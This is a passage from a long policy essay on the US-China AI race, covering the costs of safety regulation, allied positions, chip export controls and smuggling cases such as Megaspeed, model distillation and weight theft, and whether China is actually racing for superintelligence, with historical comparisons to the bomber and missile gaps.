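4. People at AI companies told him that staff time, complexity and delay would cost more than the tests themselves. They suggested a total of about 1% of training costs.
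5. The next demands of safety campaigners, such as outside audits and chips that report their location, might add another 1%.
6. If training costs 2% more, the tenfold advantage shrinks to 10 ÷ 1.02, or about 9.8.

At the rate the world's AI computing capacity has recently grown, losing 2% of compute equals losing about six days of growth. That is small even compared with a three-month lead in models. That lead is a harder test than Alexander's, because the American lead is much smaller in models than in chips.

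The figures are rough, and the 1% in the fourth step is based on informal conversations. The conclusion holds even if the errors are fairly large, but large enough errors would change it. If the rules caused a 20% loss instead of 2%, that would equal about eight weeks of growth, more than half of a three-month lead.

A weaker assumption is that delay adds only a little to the cost of training. If a $25 million test holds up a model for two months, even a rich company loses those two months. Light rules need not cause delay if companies can run the tests during training or while they prepare a release, but a slowdown is meant to cause it. Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days for each new model could use up most of a three-month lead, or somewhat less if companies kept using older models for research. Alexander's estimate is good evidence that companies can afford disclosure, testing and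 audits, but it doesn't support a long unilateral pause, and he doesn't use it to argue for one.

Alexander also distinguishes rules for a few developers from rules for everyone who uses AI. Colorado's AI Act of 2024 requires schools, hospitals and businesses that use AI for important decisions to assess it every year for discrimination. He thinks such laws could do more damage, because they discourage small organisations from adopting AI, and China hopes to win through adoption. Their benefit to people who might suffer discrimination is a separate question, but someone who worries mainly about China has more reason to object to them than to tests of the most powerful models.

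Some safety rules might help America stay ahead. SB 53 makes large developers disclose how they protect unreleased models from theft, and chips that report their location would be harder to smuggle. Disclosure alone doesn't prevent theft, so the gain from it depends on whether companies improve their defences as a result. Alexander contrasts these small effects with sales of advanced chips to China, which by one projection would cut America's compute advantage to about twofold. Some of the people who cite the race with China to oppose safety rules, including Sacks, have also favoured looser controls on chips.

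### What America's allies want

The European Union has gone furthest in passing binding rules. Its AI Act, in force since 2024, requires safety testing and incident reporting for the most powerful models and sets rules for high-risk uses such as hiring. But in July 2026 the EU postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review. By Alexander's reasoning, those are the better rules to relax if the EU wants to keep up, because they fall on many ordinary users of AI rather than on a few large developers.

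Britain organised the first international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in 2023, where 28 signatories focused on safety and fair access. The declaration from a later summit in New Delhi favours "industry-led voluntary measures" and policies that enable innovation. MeriTalk notes that this is close to the Trump administration's position. Britain still tests American and Chinese models through its AI Security Institute, but testing them does not give Britain control over them.

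The main difference between America's position and its allies' is that the allies lack control over the technology. Washington presents the spread of American technology as protection against dependence on China. The Action Plan offers the "full AI technology stack", from chips to applications, to every country willing to join "America's AI alliance". An ally that accepts depends on America instead. An American president could restrict its access to chips or models during a trade dispute, and it would have few alternatives.

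European governments are trying to build some AI computing capacity of their own. The European Commission's *AI Continent Action Plan* (2025) proposed up to five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each, and Britain's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025) recommended a twentyfold increase in public AI computing by 2030. Both plans are small compared with American companies' spending. They could support public research and sensitive government work, but neither would let Europe rival the United States in frontier AI.

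Open-weight models offer another way to limit dependence on the United States, but the best ones are Chinese. Bessent told Congress in September that America needed more open models to compete (Revell, 2026, *Bessent says US needs more open-source AI models to compete with China*). More open American models would suit the allies better than an American lead only in closed models, but would also make American advances easier for China to use.

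Allies without a frontier developer have less reason than the United States to accept danger for the sake of speed. Losing control of an advanced AI system would harm them just as much, and an American victory would leave them dependent on whoever owned the winning system. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan have more bargaining power than most allies because of their place in the chip supply chain.

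## Holding the rival back through controls on chips, equipment and models

A country that wants to stay ahead in AI can move faster itself or slow its rival down. In an early 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, Amodei called for some of both but mainly for slowing China, because moving faster leaves less time for precautions. He suggested that if export controls put America two years ahead, developers might spend six months of that on safety and still lead. The American lead in models has stayed under a year, and the controls meant to lengthen it have changed almost every year since 2022.

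### What China cannot easily replace

Export controls work only on goods that a rival can neither make nor get elsewhere. In AI, these are processors, the memory chips that supply them with data, and the machines that make both.

Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times more powerful than Huawei's best, and the gap could reach 17 times by 2027. *AI and the American Dream* (Feith, 2026), written Senate testimony by a fellow of the Hudson Institute, takes these figures from an analysis by Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations. Huawei's newest chip as of June, the Ascend 950PR, still lagged behind Nvidia's H100 from 2022. Both men support the controls, but the comparison rests on public data and product plans. Feith also cites an estimate that Huawei will produce computing power equal to 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026, or 1% to 2% of the 6.9 million estimated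 for the United States.

SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, is more optimistic about Chinese production. It expects SMIC, China's main contract chip maker, to have enough advanced capacity to make tens of millions of dies a year for Huawei's Ascend chips if it made nothing else. But a shortage of memory could still keep the number of finished chips low. Each die, the bare processor, needs stacks of high-bandwidth memory to supply it with data, and foreign companies make most of that memory. Epoch AI estimates that without the foreign supply, Huawei's output could fall to around 1% of Nvidia's by 2028.

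Feith thinks chip-making machines may matter most, because each one can keep adding to China's compute for years. The Netherlands, in coordination with Washington, has kept ASML's most advanced machines out of China since 2019. China still buys ASML's older immersion machines, along with Japanese and American equipment, so the controls depend on allies whose companies lose sales when they take part.

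Feith notes that leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have publicly named access to advanced chips as their main constraint. These leaders might exaggerate to win looser controls or more state support, but the prices Chinese buyers pay also suggest a shortage. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) notes that smuggled chips can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price.

### Four years of rules and reversals

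The October 2022 rules restricted chips that combined high processing power with fast connections to other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, which had slower connections, and sold it to China legally. Amodei told ChinaTalk that Anthropic noticed early on that training methods could get around the slower connections. The Commerce Department closed this loophole in October 2023. Nvidia then designed the H20, which is poor for training models but good for running them, and China imported almost $18 billion worth.

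In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's analysis, the rule would have sorted all countries into tiers for chip licences and put some model weights under export control. In May, after protests from industry and allies, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

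It put nothing in the rule's place, which Feith says had an unintended result. Earlier limits on Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries had become part of the Diffusion Rule, so when the rule went unenforced, a subsidiary in Malaysia or Singapore could apparently buy servers full of Blackwell chips, Nvidia's newest generation, that its parent could not import. The Commerce Department did not tell companies that such sales needed a licence until May 31, 2026.

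Policy on sales to China itself changed just as often. The administration blocked the H20 in April 2025 and allowed it again in July, after which Beijing restricted imports. On December 8, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the stronger H200 if the US government received a 25% fee, as JD Supra recounts. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the Commerce Department rule of January 15, replaced a presumption that officials would refuse such sales with a case-by-case review. Its main conditions are:

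- Sales of a chip to China may not exceed half the number sold for use in the United States.
- Exports must not delay American orders or take up factory capacity that American customers need.
- An independent American laboratory must test samples before export.
- The Chinese buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely.

The limit on the number of chips is loose, since China could buy up to a third of the two countries' combined total. Commerce under secretary Jeffrey Kessler argued that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem", according to the Bureau of Industry and Security. But the H200 was still a capable training chip. IFP, a Washington think tank, found that in December 2025, 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters mainly used chips of its generation.

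Few Nvidia H200 chips reached China, partly because of the Chinese government. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent in August. Each company had American permission for up to 100,000 chips but had to keep most of them outside the mainland. Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reported that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed products to China in the quarter to October 25, then stopped shipping them without explaining why.

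In mid-November the US government restricted Chinese companies' access to rented computing power. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announces the rule, which the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote, although the bureau normally writes such rules. Morrison Foerster explains that exporters now need a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere will provide Chinese companies with more computing power than roughly 760 H200s. Linked data centres count as one. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies. It formally repeals most of the Diffusion Rule.

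Congress may soon make some of these controls harder to reverse. McGuire (2026), in *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, expects it to pass three measures by the end of the year. One of them, the AI Overwatch Act, would write the ban on selling Blackwell chips to China into law for at least 18 months. Another, the MATCH Act, would ban exports of ASML's immersion machines to China.

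### How many chips get through

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025. The estimate combines two methods. One adds up the chips that indictments and news investigations describe as diverted, almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, and then adjusts for false allegations and undetected cases. The other multiplies the number of dealers in China by the amount each sells. The two methods give fairly similar medians, 530,000 and 700,000, but both depend on guesses about unobserved smuggling. Epoch AI assumes that investigators detect about a quarter of smuggling, with a range of 10% to 80%.

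Trade records offer a partial check on estimates of chip smuggling. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of the corresponding exports. Earlier estimates of smuggling were lower. CNAS (2025), another think tank, estimated that around 140,000 chips were smuggled to China in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

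Chinese companies also rent chips abroad, which was generally legal until the November rule. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that smuggled and rented chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI compute. If the world's computing capacity keeps growing 3.3-fold a year, China would be set back by about four months of growth if it lost a third of its compute, and by about seven if it lost half. Better enforcement could therefore add noticeably to a lead of three to nine months if a shortage of chips translated fully into slower progress, which it has not done so far.

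The Singapore company Megaspeed shows how a buyer can get around the rules. McGuire recounts that in November 2023, three weeks after Washington barred sales to Chinese-headquartered companies worldwide, Megaspeed's ownership passed to a new Singapore entity. Four days later Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider, though it had no customers or experience. It ended the year with $5.7 million in cash, but by November 2025 it had reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips worth $4.6 billion, many of which it rented to Alibaba and other Chinese companies.

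Grunewald reports that an Nvidia audit in late 2025 could not find about 50,000 of those chips. Nvidia later said it had identified "substantially" all of them at other warehouses, and Megaspeed denies smuggling. Grunewald estimates that about 40,000 H200s have entered mainland China under the American licences, fewer than the number of chips the audit could not find.

McGuire notes that the controls do not stop Chinese-owned companies from buying advanced chips inside the United States, and CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* (2026) identified two such buyers. In *Covert Compute* (2026), Kondi traced other routes to the chips through Chinese universities and Southeast Asian traders.

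### The Senate questions Nvidia

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified to the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, 2026. He had resigned in November over reports about his personal conduct, including an alleged relationship with Alice Huang, and returned less than two weeks later. American officials suspect Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive, of ties to Chinese intelligence. Huang disputes that she is a Chinese asset.

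Nvidia's Jensen Huang told the committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). In May 2025 he had said there was no evidence of diversion. He maintained that Nvidia had complied with the controls, and a Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by him or the company.

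The Senate Banking Committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott, and its senior Democrat, Elizabeth Warren, both treated the matter as a threat to national security. "Losing this race is not an option," Scott said (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Warren asked why the government had let Nvidia sell so much to China.

The hearing did not establish how many chips reached China. McGuire writes that Huang was evasive about sales to Megaspeed and argued that he could not answer for who his customers sold to. In a closed House interview two days earlier, Huang said "I do not recall" 138 times and "I don't know" 122 times, according to the committees' count reported in PBS News' *Nvidia CEO Huang said he did not know or could not recall* (2026).

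McGuire concludes that Nvidia's compliance failed badly, whether or not the company knew what Megaspeed was doing. The case also exposes a weakness in the export controls themselves, because Washington relies on chip sellers to investigate their customers even though the sellers earn more by asking fewer questions.

### Copied models and stolen weights

Chip controls do little to stop distillation, because developers copying a stronger model can collect its answers through ordinary customer accounts. Feith calls distillation "the mass IP theft of the AI age" and criticizes the White House for describing the problem in an April memo but taking no action. A bill before the Senate would identify foreign companies that do it and share the information with American developers.

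Distillation is difficult to detect because each question can look like normal use. Amodei told ChinaTalk that a distilled model often picks up the original's mannerisms, which researchers might turn into a statistical test. Such a test could identify a copy only after someone had made it. Companies can also hide their models' step-by-step reasoning, since it is especially useful to copiers, but this tells honest customers less. Distillation helps a follower keep up, but someone else has to produce the stronger model first.

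Theft of weights is more serious, because a thief who copies the file gets the whole model at once. The Diffusion Rule's control on weights would have restricted authorised transfers abroad but could not have stopped a hacker, so its repeal matters less than the security of the companies' computers. Chip controls still limit what a thief can do with the file, because running millions of copies or training a successor takes a lot of compute.

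### Chips that report their location

The proposed Chip Security Act would require chip makers to build in ways of detecting smuggling. In one method, a trusted server sends the chip a coded message and times its reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,000 kilometres of the server. A slow reply is weaker evidence of the chip's location, since the network may be congested, but a chip that never replied quickly would be worth inspecting.

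A location check would have shown sooner whether Megaspeed's missing chips were still in Southeast Asia. It would not have revealed who was renting them, because customers can rent chips without moving them.

### The case for and against denial

The case for controls depends heavily on how soon advanced AI arrives. Amodei accepted in 2025 that China would probably catch up in chips within 10 to 15 years, but he expected the critical period for AI to come by 2030. In January 2026 he argued against giving China's AI industry "a giant boost" in those years, as quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic CEO warns humanity may not be ready for advanced AI* (2026). If AI develops over decades, the controls may delay China briefly and leave it with a chip industry that no longer depends on America.

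Critics say this is already happening. *Nvidia China Chip Controls Undermined by Smuggling* (Mills, 2026) reports that Nvidia's share of China's market fell from roughly 95% in 2022 to 55% in 2025, while Chinese chip makers reached 41%. Those figures show that Chinese suppliers gained customers, but they could gain share in a market short of chips while China fell further behind in total computing power.

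Feith replies that Beijing wanted self-reliance long before the controls, and that China came to dominate solar panels, batteries and high-speed rail without comparable American restrictions. His examples also show how often China succeeds once it commits to an industry. Beijing's limits on H20 and H200 imports support his main point, because they show that it was willing to leave its own developers short of chips. The American controls probably strengthened Beijing's resolve to become self-reliant by showing that Washington could cut off supplies.

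Huang objects on commercial grounds. He said in April that giving up the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Nvidia does lose revenue, and by Mills's figures China accounted for 9% of its sales in the 2026 financial year, but the loss is smaller when chips are scarce because Nvidia can sell them to other buyers. Feith adds that chips sold to China help Chinese cloud and AI companies compete with American ones in other countries.

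Nobody knows how long the controls have delayed Chinese developers. American companies outspend Chinese ones so heavily that they would have far more chips even without the controls. The controls have probably widened the gap in compute, but Chinese developers have offset much of it by using chips more efficiently and learning from American models. No export rule requires American developers to use the extra time to work on safety.

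The remaining objection is that these controls make the race more hostile. A government that expects its rival to use every advantage to keep it behind has less reason to show restraint. In the race model by Stafford and colleagues, a capable laggard that dreads losing may take the greatest risks.

### Denial as a bargaining chip

Amodei wants to restrict China's access to chips and seek an agreement with Beijing at the same time. In 2025 he doubted that much cooperation was possible without compelling evidence of danger, but thought even an agreement that made things 10% safer was worth having. Rivals have often negotiated while restricting trade, so the two policies can coexist. But he needs the controls to preserve the lead that would let the United States slow down without falling behind, and that lead would shrink if Washington gave them up in exchange for an agreement.

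The trade could still be worthwhile if China gave up more time than it gained. Suppose a deal let China increase its compute by half, which is about four months of growth at the recent rate. If China verifiably slowed its frontier development by a year in return, America would still gain time for safety.

Washington has already bargained with export controls, but over trade. Reuters links the H200 decision to Trump's summit with Xi and to months of lobbying by Huang. Feith says that after Beijing threatened retaliation, the administration also shelved a rule that would have extended restrictions to companies at least half owned by a blacklisted firm. Washington got a fee from the first concession and avoided retaliation with the second, but neither secured a limit on Chinese AI. Both also gave Beijing reason to think that pressure alone might loosen the controls.

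Rented computing is the safest concession to offer China, because America could cut it off if China broke the deal. As Amodei pointed out, China would keep any model it had already trained, but it would lose the means to train the next one. A chip delivered to China is much harder to take back, and a chip-making machine would strengthen China for years after an agreement collapsed. In early 2026, however, Washington allowed chips to be sold outright without asking for any restraint in AI development. The November rule gives it a better option, because officials could license rented computing in exchange for Chinese limits and withdraw the licences later.

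## How China sees the contest, and whether both sides are racing for the same thing

Washington presents its chip controls as protection against a dangerous rival, while Chinese officials see them as an attempt to hold their country down. Both views can be sincere. Political scientists call it a security dilemma when one state's defensive steps make another feel threatened and the response leaves both less safe.

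In a 1978 article, the American political scientist Robert Jervis argued that the security dilemma gets worse when attack is easier than defence, and when states can't tell whether others are preparing to attack or to defend themselves. A state can build a fortress without alarming its neighbours because a fortress can't be used to invade them, but a tank division can either defend a border or cross it. When both conditions hold, a case Jervis called "doubly dangerous", even peaceful states arm themselves and assume the worst about others who do the same.

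Advanced AI comes close to it. A model that finds software flaws for a hospital to repair can find the same flaws for an attacker. Anyone who expects recursive self-improvement to give the leader a lasting advantage will also want to move first. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) adds that nobody can count AI as they count planes or missiles. Tests of its abilities are also imprecise, so two governments can study the same models and disagree about who is ahead.

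The security dilemma explains only conflict between states that mainly want to be safe. If one state wants to dominate the other, the other's fear is justified and reassurance only helps the aggressor. Whether the idea applies to the AI contest therefore depends largely on what China is trying to achieve.

### How each government looks to the other

The White House's AI plan of July 2025 opens by stating that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. Samm Sacks of New America, a Washington think tank, was in Shanghai for an AI conference when the plan came out. Transformer reports that a Chinese participant in one meeting there said the plan made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails. This is only one person's remark, but it describes how aggressive language in one country can weaken advocates of caution in the other.

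In June 2026 the US government demanded that Anthropic cut off all foreign nationals from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic had no practical way to check its users' nationality, so it took both models offline worldwide. *Governance walls shouldn't hold back the future of AI* (Wang and Zhang, 2026), published in the state newspaper China Daily, compared the demand to Cold War tactics. Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, said the brief restrictions were meant to keep infrastructure safe, according to *Anthropic, China and why Pax Silica architect thinks the US can keep* (Seth, 2026). But a country without access to the best hacking model can't use it to check its own networks. In August, *China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos* (Stan, 2026) reported that China promoted open AI in public while privately fearing Mythos, a closed American model.

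American officials have long warned that Chinese law can force companies to help the army and the intelligence services. Chinese analysts now raise the same concern about American companies, according to the Atlantic Council's *Chinese narratives around Anthropic highlight contradictions for the US*. Anthropic is a recent example. Fudan University's *AI risks come to fore amid standoff with Anthropic* cites Western media reports that the US military used Anthropic's model, Claude, in actions against Venezuela and Iran. When Anthropic refused to allow Claude to be used for fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, the administration ordered agencies to stop using it, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk.

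China's open-weight models look just as ambiguous to Washington. Chinese diplomats present AI cooperation as a way to share the technology's benefits with poorer countries. But the Chinese army also uses DeepSeek's models, and a Chinese developer with no interest in weapons can't stop the army from using a model it has published. Cheap models could also make other countries dependent on Chinese suppliers.

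### What Chinese policy and spending show

China's most detailed national AI strategy is the AI Plus initiative, which the State Council, China's cabinet, set out in August 2025. It aims for smart devices and AI agents to reach more than 70% adoption by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. Transformer notes that the policy never mentions AGI or superintelligence. China's main economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, which changed whole economies without giving one country permanent control of the world.

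In its Five-Year Plan of March 2026, China said it would "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", which is cautious wording for a national goal. The Chinese term is also closer to "general-purpose AI", so it can mean a tool for many industries rather than a machine that matches people at everything.

China's Global AI Governance Action Plan, published in July 2025, three days after the American plan, is weaker evidence. It proposes international cooperation on safety testing, help for poorer countries and support for open-source AI. China may be sincere about these proposals, but it would give up little by carrying them out, and none of them would limit how powerful a Chinese model could become.

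Since 2023, China has required companies that offer the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. They must also keep its output in line with "core socialist values". These requirements show that Beijing will delay products to keep political control. But the rules exempt research that companies don't offer to the public, so a developer could train a far more dangerous model in private without breaking them. A national safety framework from September 2025 lists loss of control over AI as a risk, but it is not legally binding.

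China's spending also suggests limited ambitions so far. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites a 1 trillion yuan Chinese investment in AI and robotics as a sign of growing government interest. The investment is a fund that the government expects to raise over 20 years, partly from private investors, or about $7 billion a year. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together planned to spend over 90 times as much in 2026. The fund is only one part of Chinese state support, but Transformer also found no concerted move to centralise the country's compute, as a serious state project to build AGI would need to do.

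Company founders are more ambitious. The heads of DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI, and Alibaba's Eddie Wu has called artificial superintelligence the ultimate goal. Their budgets are far smaller than those of their American rivals. Z.ai had raised about $2 billion by early 2026, including its IPO, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. Chinese researchers also disagree more about how to reach AGI. Zhu Songchun, who runs a state-backed institute for general AI in Beijing, doubts that ever-larger language models will be enough. He and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of computing's highest prize, the Turing Award, think AGI will need a body that can act in the physical world.

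### Two readings of the same evidence

People who believe China is racing can cite Xi Jinping's speech to a Politburo study session in April 2025, in which he called AI a "strategic technology" and urged officials to master advanced chips and basic software (*Mutually Assured Deregulation*, 2025). The historian Niall Ferguson sees two barely controlled races, one between a handful of companies and one between two superpowers (Ferguson, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*).

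But in the same speech, Xi warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges". A government could also want its own chips for many reasons besides superintelligence. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, told Transformer that the Communist Party asks what a technology can do for its economic, political and social goals five years ahead. On this reading, China wants AI in its factories, hospitals and offices, and cares less about who builds the most powerful model.

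The second reading fits the government's behaviour better, but two of the usual arguments for it are weak. One is that China has no state programme to build AGI. America has none either, and its companies are racing anyway. The other is that Chinese firms focus on efficiency and adoption. They might do this even if they badly wanted to build superintelligence first, because they are short of chips. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, similarly says that betting everything on compute wouldn't make sense for Chinese labs.

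The evidence suggests that China's government mainly wants AI to be widely used, and that several Chinese companies want AGI but can't spend as much as American companies. So developers in the two countries are partly pursuing the same goal, but their governments mostly aren't.

Whether China is racing for the same thing as the United States matters less to how long an American pause could safely last than to how China would respond to American restraint. Chinese developers are three to nine months behind and still improving, so they could overtake a halted American industry even without racing to do so. But a government that isn't set on superintelligence gives up less by agreeing not to build it.

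### What changed in 2026

Much of the evidence that China isn't racing dates from 2025, and some of it is becoming outdated. China's leading developers now have more money. The Information reports that DeepSeek raised more than $7 billion, a record sum, in a deal that keeps its chief executive in absolute control and stops investors from selling their shares for five years. Those terms suit a company with a long-term research goal. But the four American companies plan to spend about $7 billion every four days in 2026.

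Chinese institutions are also following the idea of recursive self-improvement. A centre at Fudan University summarised an Anthropic report on the subject, including its figure that Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged at the company as of May 2026. The summary also covered the risk that AI could start to improve faster than governments can respond. This does not show that China is racing to develop self-improving AI, but we can no longer assume that Chinese officials dismiss the idea as an American fantasy.

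In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues still judged that China did not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. They noted that neither country had the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. They also warned that China might feel forced to race if the belief that a race was under way became widespread.

### How China answered Amodei

Amodei's September essay proposed slowing AI down while keeping advanced chips from China, and Chinese officials responded mainly to the chip restrictions. The commerce ministry called the proposal "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI", as Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun condemned "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition".

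The Global Times, a Communist Party newspaper, quoted experts who agreed with the ministries. Xiang Ligang, a technology commentator, complained that Amodei was openly trying to widen the American lead while admitting he would eventually need China's cooperation. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. Two days later, *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), in the same newspaper, argued that the companies asking for a slowdown and the officials rejecting one both wanted to contain China. It quoted the telecoms analyst Ma Jihua, who said of American companies, "They all want others to slow down while they keep running."

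A party newspaper chooses its experts deliberately, so these articles show what Beijing wanted readers to think, not how Chinese specialists are divided. Some of the objections are still fair, and many American critics share Ma's complaint. In *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026), Xin Qiang of Fudan University said that concern about China was pushing safety and long-term risks aside in American policy, which is close to what Trump and Johnson had said that week.

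Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher who writes low-level code that makes models run fast on chips, expects AI to match or surpass him at this work within six months to a year. He keeps working on AI because other companies would build the same models and end his career anyway. "I have no choice but to join the cruel arms race, too," he wrote in a blog post that Zhang (2026) translated for the newsletter ChinaTalk in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*.

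American companies defend their own work in much the same way, and Liu, like them, cares who develops advanced AI first. He thinks everyone should have cheap, open access to the best AI and doesn't trust Anthropic or OpenAI to provide it. He wrote that Anthropic controlling the most advanced AI would be as serious as "letting Hitler get the atomic bomb before the Allies", which corresponds to a very high level of enmity in the race models.

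Liu speaks only for himself, and the race he describes is more between companies than countries. DeepSeek neither endorsed his post nor asked him to take it down. But readers on Chinese technology forums overwhelmingly supported him, and several large news sites covered the post sympathetically. Zhang thinks Chinese technologists, who until recently believed they shared a project with their American colleagues, are concluding that the Americans are motivated only by hostility to China. She also thinks analysts in Beijing misread American companies because they look for a coordinated plot and miss the sincere beliefs and the quarrels. If she is right, they will probably also misread an honest offer to slow down.

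### When states misjudged their rivals

In 2022, Haydn Belfield and Christian Ruhl argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that policymakers should distrust claims of new arms races, because the United States had been wrong about several earlier ones.

In the mid-1950s, American officials feared a "bomber gap". At a 1955 air show, Soviet pilots reportedly flew the same few bombers past foreign observers more than once, and US intelligence later predicted that the Soviet Union would have hundreds by the end of the decade. Congress gave the Air Force more money than President Eisenhower had requested. American U-2 spy planes began flying over the Soviet Union in 1956, and their photographs showed far fewer bombers than expected. The 1961 count of Soviet missiles showed that the "missile gap" that followed was also imaginary.

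The fear of a German atomic bomb had the largest consequences, and the American response shows that a project begun out of fear of a rival can continue after the reason for it has gone. Germany decided in 1942, the year the Manhattan Project got under way, not to attempt a full-scale bomb programme. By the end of 1944, an American intelligence team had captured papers showing how little the Germans had achieved. The American project continued, and Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist to leave it on grounds of conscience.

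Rendall and colleagues note that such exaggerations often came from groups with privileged information and something to gain. The US Air Force, for example, made some of the highest estimates of Soviet strength and wanted more bombers and missiles. Similarly, according to Transformer, Sam Altman told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim was "just being used as a sales pitch".

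But governments have underestimated rivals too. In 1949 the CIA thought the Soviet Union would most probably have an atomic bomb in mid-1953, but the Soviets had already tested one that August, after a secret crash programme helped by spies. During the 1960s, American forecasts repeatedly underestimated how many long-range missiles the Soviet Union would have. The Soviet Union also built biological weapons in secret after signing the treaty that banned them. Governments with poor information have made large errors in both directions, so the history doesn't show that fear of a rival is usually mistaken. Photographs and captured papers were better evidence than speeches.

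### "The Most Dangerous Fiction"

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, makes the best-known case that the AI race is another such error. In his paper "The Most Dangerous Fiction", he argues that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win, and that the claim that both countries seek superintelligence and lasting dominance comes almost entirely from people in or associated with the United States. He also argues that companies use this claim to resist regulation and attract government support.

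He calls the story dangerous because people act on it. If American leaders describe AI as too powerful for a rival to have, American developers will cut corners and China may join a race it had not been running. He also worries that the two governments, and factions within each, have very different ideas of what is at stake. He asks whether nuclear deterrence would have worked if leaders had disagreed wildly about what a nuclear weapon could do.

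His evidence about the American side is strong, but his evidence about China comes mostly from public documents, and a state racing in secret would publish the same reassuring ones. Some of the support for his view also comes from people connected to him or his work. The author of Transformer's article wrote a paper with him, and Rendall and colleagues rely partly on his work, so the three findings aren't independent, though this doesn't make any of them wrong.

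Even if China isn't hiding anything, it could still respond to an American breakthrough after it happened. The Lowy Institute published an argument that Chinese labs would probably be well placed to follow closely if American labs achieved superintelligence. If so, China's present lack of interest gives Washington little evidence of what China would do in a crisis.

### What evidence would separate the two readings

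American fears of a bomber gap and a missile gap ended when the United States could count Soviet aircraft and missiles. There are fewer things to count in AI, but a state racing for superintelligence would still behave differently from one that wanted AI to be widely used.

| Evidence | What a race for superintelligence would look like | What has happened so far |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | One or two projects receive most of the best chips | No sign of a concerted effort to centralise it |
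| Foreign chips | Beijing lets developers buy as many as they can | Beijing has limited imports of Nvidia's H20 and H200 |
| Openness | The best models and research disappear from view | Developers still publish strong models, though Anthropic thinks they are starting to keep the best private |
| Researchers | The state restricts travel and contact with foreigners | Reports in 2025 of warnings to AI leaders to avoid the United States |
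| Money | Spending far beyond what customers could repay | Much lower than in America, but rising |

Compute is the best indicator, because large data centres are hard to hide from satellites and a secret project would take chips away from paying customers. The other indicators are easier to misread. Beijing may limit chip imports because it isn't in a hurry, or because it is preparing for a longer race with its own chips. The travel warnings reportedly reflected a fear that the United States would detain researchers or press them for secrets. A security dilemma would produce that fear even if neither country wanted superintelligence.

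Beijing's intentions can also change quickly. It could order its cloud companies to pool their chips within months, so proof that it isn't racing today could soon be out of date. Its computing capacity changes more slowly, and China would start such a project with far less compute than its American rivals.

Beijing has given one hint of what it would want from AI talks with the United States. In August 2026, a social media account that often signals official thinking wrote that "genuine security threats" must be kept apart from "mere technological competition", and that all parties must draw the line together, according to the Deccan Chronicle's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue*. A government that wanted AI mainly for its economy would ask for this, but so would one that wanted the chip controls lifted before it started to race.

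## Deterrence by the threat of sabotage

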